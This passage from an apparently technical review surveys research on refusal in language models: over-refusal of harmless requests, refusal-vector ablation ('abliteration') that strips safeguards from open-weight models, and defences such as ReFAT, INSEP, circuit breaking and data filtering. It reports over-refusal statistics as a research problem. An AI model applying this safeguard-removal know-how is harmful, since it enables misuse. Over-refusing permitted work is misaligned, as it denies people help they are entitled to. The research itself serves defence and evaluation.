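Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested the method on three of the same models. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples that included harmful requests, harmless ones and look-alikes. They also tried a form of fine-tuning with its own projection. The table shows average compliance on five over-refusal tests, calculated from their results.

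| Model | Original | Cleaned false-refusal vector | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.7% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 82.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 61.9% | 84.0% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 60.0% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 86.8% |

The vector edit reduced over-refusal in all three models, and it helped on OKTest much more than Wang and colleagues had found. It also lowered the safety score in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.5 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but together with the original results they suggest that the edit slightly reduces safety. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced over-refusal about as much and never lowered the JailbreakBench score.

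In the last column, the projection applies to the training updates instead of the activations. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. Chen and colleagues found that the pushes from harmful examples, which teach refusal, are concentrated in a few directions. They remove those directions from the pushes that come from look-alikes:

g' = g − Pg

Here g is the update from a look-alike, and P projects onto the main directions of the harmful updates. Compliance was about 2 to 7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The full method adds a term that pushes harmful requests and look-alikes apart in the last layer, which raised compliance further.

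They added this term because, in plots of Llama-2 7B's activations, harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them were separate in the middle layers but increasingly mixed in later ones. The plots show only two dimensions, so the groups could still be separate in dimensions not shown.

### When over-refusal depends on the task

A single false-refusal vector can remove over-refusal cleanly only if mistaken refusals share a direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, dispute that they do. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks, such as translating sensitive text or judging its sentiment. For example, the model should be able to label the question "How to kill a person?" as positive, negative or neutral without answering it.

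In the middle layers, the model's activations formed a cluster for each task. The prompts it wrongly refused lay inside their task's cluster, only a short distance from the prompts it answered, and the direction of that shift varied by task. Harmful requests that the model refused were shifted from answered prompts in much the same direction whatever the task.

To put a number on this, Maskey and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each task and looked for the one direction that best summarised the set. It captured 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the over-refusal directions. If a set contains six directions of equal length, all with the same cosine c to one another, the captured share is

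(1 + 5c) / 6

Six unrelated directions would give 17% and six identical ones 100%. On this assumption, 79.7% corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.76 and 46.9% to one of 0.36. The over-refusal directions are therefore still partly aligned.

Such differences between tasks would limit what a single cleaned vector can remove. Suppose the harmful direction is (1, 0, 0), and needless refusal shifts translation prompts by (0.6, 0.8, 0) and sentiment prompts by (0.6, 0, 0.8). The average shift is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and projecting out the harmful direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.4). Ablating that vector turns the translation shift into (0.6, 0.4, −0.4). The translation-specific part falls only from 0.8 to 0.4, and the edit adds an unwanted change of −0.4 along the sentiment direction. Removing both task-specific parts requires ablating two directions.

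The evidence for this geometry is much weaker outside Llama. The best single direction captured 78.9% of the harmful-refusal directions and 74.6% of the over-refusal directions in Qwen2.5 7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma 3 4B. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat the contrast as established only in Llama.

Noise could also account for some of the difference between the tasks' directions. Most of the tasks where Llama often over-refused had only 11 to 18 mistaken refusals to average. The displacements were also short, and sampling error distorts short vectors more, which would make the directions look less alike than they are. Over-refused prompts also needed more dimensions to account for 80% of their variation, but that count reflects variation in task and wording as well as in refusal.

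### What a global edit removes

Maskey and colleagues then ablated the harmful-refusal direction and compared the fall in over-refusals with the fall in correct refusals. They also tested their earlier task-conditioned edit, which changes activations according to the task. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B alongside the same calculation for Llama-2 7B, which uses Wang and colleagues' figures for harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard. A ratio above 1 means the edit reduced over-refusals more than correct refusals.

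| Model and edit | Fall in mistaken refusals (points) | Fall in correct refusals (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful-refusal direction | 30 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, task-conditioned edit | 55 | 35 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2 7B, true-refusal vector | 85.2 | 90.7 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2 7B, false-refusal vector, uncleaned | 85.2 | 43.8 | 1.95 |
| Llama-2 7B, false-refusal vector, cleaned | 50.8 | 0.8 | 64 |

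In both studies, ablating the harmful-refusal direction was a bad remedy for over-refusal. That result is not evidence against ablating the cleaned false-refusal vector, which leaves the harmful-refusal direction in place. The ratio of 64 is not a reliable estimate, because it depends on a fall of 0.8 points, which is a single request. With the higher harmful compliance in the main experiment, the ratio would be about 13.

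The task-conditioned edit eliminated the mistaken refusals, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 30%, so it is hard to call the edit safe. Each experiment was run only once, on a small sample, and the original set of five tasks contained only 48 mistaken refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

The studies also define over-refusal differently. Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a harmless task, however harmful the text is. By this definition, a model over-refuses if it declines to translate a question about making a poisonous gas, though some developers would want it to decline. The look-alike requests in OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest are meant to be harmless in themselves. Nobody seems to have tested the cleaned false-refusal vector on translation and sentiment tasks, which would show whether one vector is enough for both kinds of over-refusal.

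### Adding refusal without touching harmless prompts

A developer may instead want a model to refuse more, especially when users disguise harmful requests to get past its training. Adding the refusal vector to every activation achieves this but seriously harms the model's general performance. When Wang and colleagues added the true-refusal vector to compensate for lost refusals, MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores fell and perplexity rose. TruthfulQA scores improved, apparently because models that decline to answer score better on that benchmark.

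AlphaSteer instead adds a vector that depends on the activation:

x' = x + Δx

Multiplying a prompt's activation x by the learned matrix Δ gives nearly zero for harmless prompts and a vector close to the raw refusal vector r for harmful ones. For example, suppose each activation has three numbers, the third is always zero for harmless prompts, and a harmful request produces (3, 2, 5). A matrix that divides the third number by 5 and multiplies r by the result adds all of r to the harmful request's activation and nothing to the activation of any harmless prompt.

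The null space of harmless activations is the set of directions they never use. Sheng and colleagues also treat the least-used directions as unused, as AlphaEdit does. Unlike Cristofano, they do not clean r. Any maths or syntax in r does not matter for a harmless prompt that receives almost none of r.

They tested the method on seven types of disguised attack, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The table compares it with adding the raw vector to everything, and with a version of Wang and colleagues' approach, which first subtracts the part of the refusal vector linked to mistaken refusals. XSTest measures compliance with harmless requests that look harmful. AlpacaEval compares answers to general instructions with those of the original model, which scores 50.

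| Model and edit | Attacks refused | XSTest | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 48.0 | 92.4 | 45 | 81 | 50.0 |
| Raw vector added | 100 | 4.0 | 37 | 65 | 10.4 |
| Cleaned vector added | 82.8 | 62.0 | 48 | 80 | 47.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 46 | 84 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 20.6 | 97.2 | 67 | 96 | 50.0 |
| Raw vector added | 100 | 71.6 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
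| Cleaned vector added | 80.3 | 72.0 | 48 | 66 | 27.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 65 | 95 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 24.7 | 82.0 | 44 | 79 | 50.0 |
| Raw vector added | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cleaned vector added | 42.1 | 87.6 | 41 | 68 | 40.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 43 | 79 | 48.5 |

With AlphaSteer, maths scores fell by no more than two points, and the models refused more than 90% of the attacks on average. The maths scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 problems per test and a standard error of roughly four or five points on MATH. Losses of a few points could therefore go unnoticed, but a collapse like the one the raw vector caused in Qwen and Gemma would not.

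Adding the cleaned vector also preserved much more maths performance than adding the raw one. This is only weak support for Cristofano. The cleaned vector produced fewer refusals, so it may have been a weaker edit, and the cleaning removed a false-refusal component rather than a maths one.

A low maths score may reflect refusals rather than lost ability. Another method in the comparison, which adds the refusal vector only when an activation passes a threshold, scored zero on both maths tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think the threshold rule misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts, so the models refused to solve them.

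AlphaSteer's protection depends on how well the sample of harmless prompts covers what users ask. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, warn that the method is prone to overfitting when data are scarce, because its matrix has so many entries (nearly 17 million when each activation has 4,096 numbers). Their own method trains a small classifier in each layer to decide how strongly to steer each token, and they report that it better balances reducing toxic text with preserving performance. However, they were evaluating their own method, and the comparison covered toxicity rather than refusal. Sheng and colleagues say they have not tested AlphaSteer on larger models or on models that reason at length.

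## What does separability mean for the safety training of open-weight models?

Developers can edit a model to reduce over-refusal before they release it. Once the weights are public, anyone can edit the model, and in many models an edit can remove most refusals with little loss of other abilities. Refusal training alone therefore doesn't protect an open model from someone determined to misuse it, although it still affects everyone who uses the model unedited.

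A company that keeps its weights private can also filter prompts and answers, but developers of open models cannot, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out. They also cannot assume that newer models will be safer by default, because Young (2026) found that newer releases were not uniformly more resistant to refusal removal than their predecessors.

The risk of an open model therefore depends on what it can do without its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* finds no sign in public documents that developers test this comprehensively. Meta, for example, generally gives no numerical estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

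### Does cheap removal mean that refusal was cheap to train?

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave safely. Cristofano argues that his results challenge the idea that this tax is inevitable, because he could remove refusal with little measured damage. But removing refusal and training it are different changes, with separate costs:

tax = ability before safety training − ability after safety training

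cost of removal = ability after safety training − ability after the edit

Suppose a model scores 70 on a maths test before safety training, 60 after it, and 59 once someone has ablated its refusal vector. Safety training lowered the score by ten points, and ablation lowered it by one more. If the model had scored 60 before safety training, the training would not have changed the score, but ablation would still have lowered it by one point. Cristofano compares models only after safety training, so he cannot tell these cases apart.

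Ablating refusal may not restore the benchmark points a model lost in safety training. Safety training can change weights throughout the model, while ablation removes one component of its activations. If training has damaged the weights the model uses to solve equations, ablating the refusal vector does not repair them.

Cristofano's results are more relevant to whether training a model to refuse must reduce its other abilities. If a model has nearly the same abilities with and without its refusals, refusal itself does not reduce them. Any loss must come from how developers train refusal, and a better training method might avoid it. However, Cristofano's edit lowered perplexity on code in all five models. If lower perplexity meant greater ability, as he suggests, these models would have been better at code without their refusals, which hints at a loss.

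### The cost to reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much ability models lose through safety training. They took three 32B models that other researchers had trained to reason at length and further trained them on about 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the data, the reasoning before each refusal was always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In the other, taken from the SafeChain dataset, the reasoning discussed each request at length.

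The table shows each model's results before safety training, after training on short refusals, and after training on long ones. Accuracy is measured on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and harmful answers are given as a percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | 58.6 / 35.4 / 51.5 | 60.4 / 0.8 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 55.6 / 40.4 / 54.5 | 50.7 / 6.3 / 42.1 |
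| LIMO 32B | 49.5 / 34.8 / 41.4 | 29.5 / 1.2 / 30.5 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. It also cut s1.1's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 91.6% to 48.8%, below the 65.2% that the underlying Qwen model scored before reasoning training. Training on long refusals lowered the score only to 87.4%.

These losses are large, but refusal itself may not have caused them. The short examples also taught the models to stop reasoning after one sentence, which could have carried over to science and maths. The safety data included no ordinary problems to counteract this. Training another copy of each model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss came from the short format.

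The results for LIMO also suggest that some of the loss had little to do with safety. Training on long refusals lowered its accuracy by eight points without reducing harmful answers, although chance could explain part of that fall. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which would include LIMO's.

The DeepSeek model lost only one point after training on long refusals. Huang and colleagues suggest this was because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled text the smaller model would produce anyway. But its harmful answers also fell less than those of s1.1.

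*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several later attempts to reduce the loss of reasoning ability from safety training. During that training, one method freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. This resembles Cristofano's protection of capabilities, but developers apply it while they train refusal. The paper also cites evidence that shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and ability, which suggests that short reasoning alone does not explain the losses in Huang and colleagues' models.

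Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They warn that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered scores on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The tax therefore occurs in some models, and its size depends heavily on the training data and method.

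### Training against simulated removal

If refusal depends on a single direction, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) do this with a method they call ReFAT. During training, they ablate the refusal direction for some of the harmful requests but still train the model to refuse them. The model can then refuse only by using other information in its activations. The direction changes as the weights change, so they keep re-estimating it. They also train on harmless requests with helpful answers, to preserve ordinary behaviour.

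The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers after its refusal direction was ablated. The middle column is a control, with the same training data but no simulated removal.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | MMLU, original → ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

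Simulated removal clearly helped in all three models. General knowledge declined only slightly, though Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversation quality, fell from 7.24 to 6.98. Yu and colleagues did not report separate tests of maths, code or long reasoning, so they could have missed a loss of the kind Huang and colleagues found.

They also tested the models with nearly the same edit they had used in training. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of six published defences on eight models. Their score combined how rarely a model gave harmful answers under five kinds of attack, how well it behaved on ordinary requests, and how much of its MMLU score it kept. ReFAT averaged 0.39, compared with 0.47 for no added defence, and did worse than no added defence on five of the eight models.

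In Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score after plain ablation was 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, so the defence barely worked even against the kind of edit it was designed to resist. But Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with its published default settings, and Yu and colleagues had chosen ReFAT's for other models. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, most of the defences they tuned improved. The poor result may therefore mean that ReFAT needs careful tuning for each model rather than that its mechanism fails.

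### Refusals spread over more tokens

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that refusal is easy to remove because typical refusals are short and formulaic. They trained three models on longer refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly decline, then explain the ethical reasons. They expected this to spread the refusal signal over many tokens and directions. The training set contained 4,289 harmful prompts with these longer refusals and 5,711 harmless prompts with ordinary answers.

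The table shows refusal rates and MMLU scores before and after removal of the refusal direction.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, extended | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

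Refusal fell by less than 10 points in the models trained on extended refusals, compared with about 80 points in the original models. This defence lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity on web text by about 10–18%, so it did not fully preserve general ability.

Removal then did more damage than before in two of the three models, with MMLU falling by 4.6 points in Llama-2 and 5.2 in the smaller Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more intertwined with the model's other functions. If so, separability depends partly on how developers train refusal, and they can reduce it. However, the 3B model lost only half a point and kept most of its refusals.

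The experiment did not include a model trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so we cannot tell how much of the protection came from the length of the refusals. The scoring may also make the defence look stronger than it is. A language model judged whether each answer was safe, so an edited model that gave the neutral overview without refusing could still have counted as refusing.

### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

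INSEP is Brugere and colleagues' own defence, and it reduces the difference that removal methods rely on. At several layers, they measure how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts:

d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

The means and variances are those of the activations' components along the refusal direction. If the means are 10 and 2 and each variance is 4, then d is 64/8, or 8. If training moves the means to 6 and 5 and leaves the variances at 4, d falls to 1/8. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor would not lower d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink equally.

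Training lowers d but also requires the model to keep its original refusals and its helpful answers to harmless prompts. The model must therefore keep the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, unlike in concept erasure, but in a form that a difference of means does not capture well.

INSEP averaged 0.80 on the combined score, against 0.56 for the next best defence. Harm scores alone would have been misleading. For example, a small Llama model with one rival defence had a harm score of only 0.003, but it also refused 86% of harmless test requests.

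INSEP's lead is less certain than the size of the benchmark suggests, because Brugere and colleagues designed both the defence and the score. They did not test the defence against further training on harmful data, or against someone who adapts the removal method to the defended model. They describe it as a way to make removal harder, but how much harder it would be for a determined attacker is unclear.

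### Acting on the harmful content

Other defences target what the model would use to answer a harmful request. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text are at right angles to their original values, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. This is meant to disrupt harmful answers even if the model does not refuse.

Its protection varies widely between models. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, it raised the combined score from 0.38 to 0.77 in a 1B Llama model but made no useful difference in Qwen2.5 7B. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that it quickly stopped working after further training, even on harmless text.

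They therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning, by training several 6.9B models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A two-stage version, which checked documents with certain keywords more closely, used less than 1% of the total training compute.

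The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, as measured by questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. This was more than ten times the resistance of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues added after training. They saw no loss from filtering in abilities unrelated to biology.

Filtering training data is less vulnerable to refusal ablation in principle, because removing refusal cannot reveal knowledge the model never acquired. But filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and hazardous information in the prompt. Filtering is also unlikely to prevent harmful uses that need no specialist knowledge, such as writing a blackmail letter, because any model that can write a persuasive letter can probably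 write a threatening one.

### Claims of durability

Later tests have also cast doubt on earlier claims of durable protection. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reported that its method, TAR, withstood hundreds of steps of further training and preserved harmless abilities. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, partly because later studies had found that it struggled to resist such training and made the model less fluent.

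Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several methods of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying on them too heavily. They recommend that researchers limit each claim to a precisely described threat. This matters for refusal removal because most earlier tests of durability used harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to change its internal representations with fewer resources and without any training. A defence that does well on the usual test can therefore still fail against ablation.

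### Should researchers publish better removal methods?

One argument for publishing better methods of removing refusal is that safety testers need them to measure a model's risk accurately. Testers who used a crude edit that damaged the model's reasoning would underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

Research on removing refusals has also led to defences such as ReFAT, which Yu and colleagues built on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had published. Brugere and colleagues argue that withholding their test results would have left people relying on defences that do not work, and that automated removal tools were already public. Refusals can also serve purposes other than safety. Frank used the same kind of vector to study political censorship, and Yu and colleagues warn that their defence could help an operator suppress any content it dislikes.

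The case against publication begins with the fact that nobody can recall a released model. A better removal method works on models people have already downloaded, whereas most of the defences above protect only later releases. The argument that removal tools already exist is weakest when a new method does something they cannot, such as preserve long reasoning, because the edited models would then be more useful for harmful work as well as for safety tests.

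Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Brugere and colleagues reported how the defences performed but released neither the defended models nor the attacked ones. This makes it harder for others to check their results, though giving trusted testers access to the models could help. The case for publishing measurements and defences is stronger than the case for publishing ready-to-use tools that remove safeguards, because developers can learn that a safeguard fails without everyone receiving the means to remove it.

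Cristofano calls his method a tool for editing behaviour and does not claim that it makes models safer. Its effect on misuse may be small for short tasks, since most models can still do them after ablation with raw vectors. The effect could be larger for long reasoning, which he did not test.
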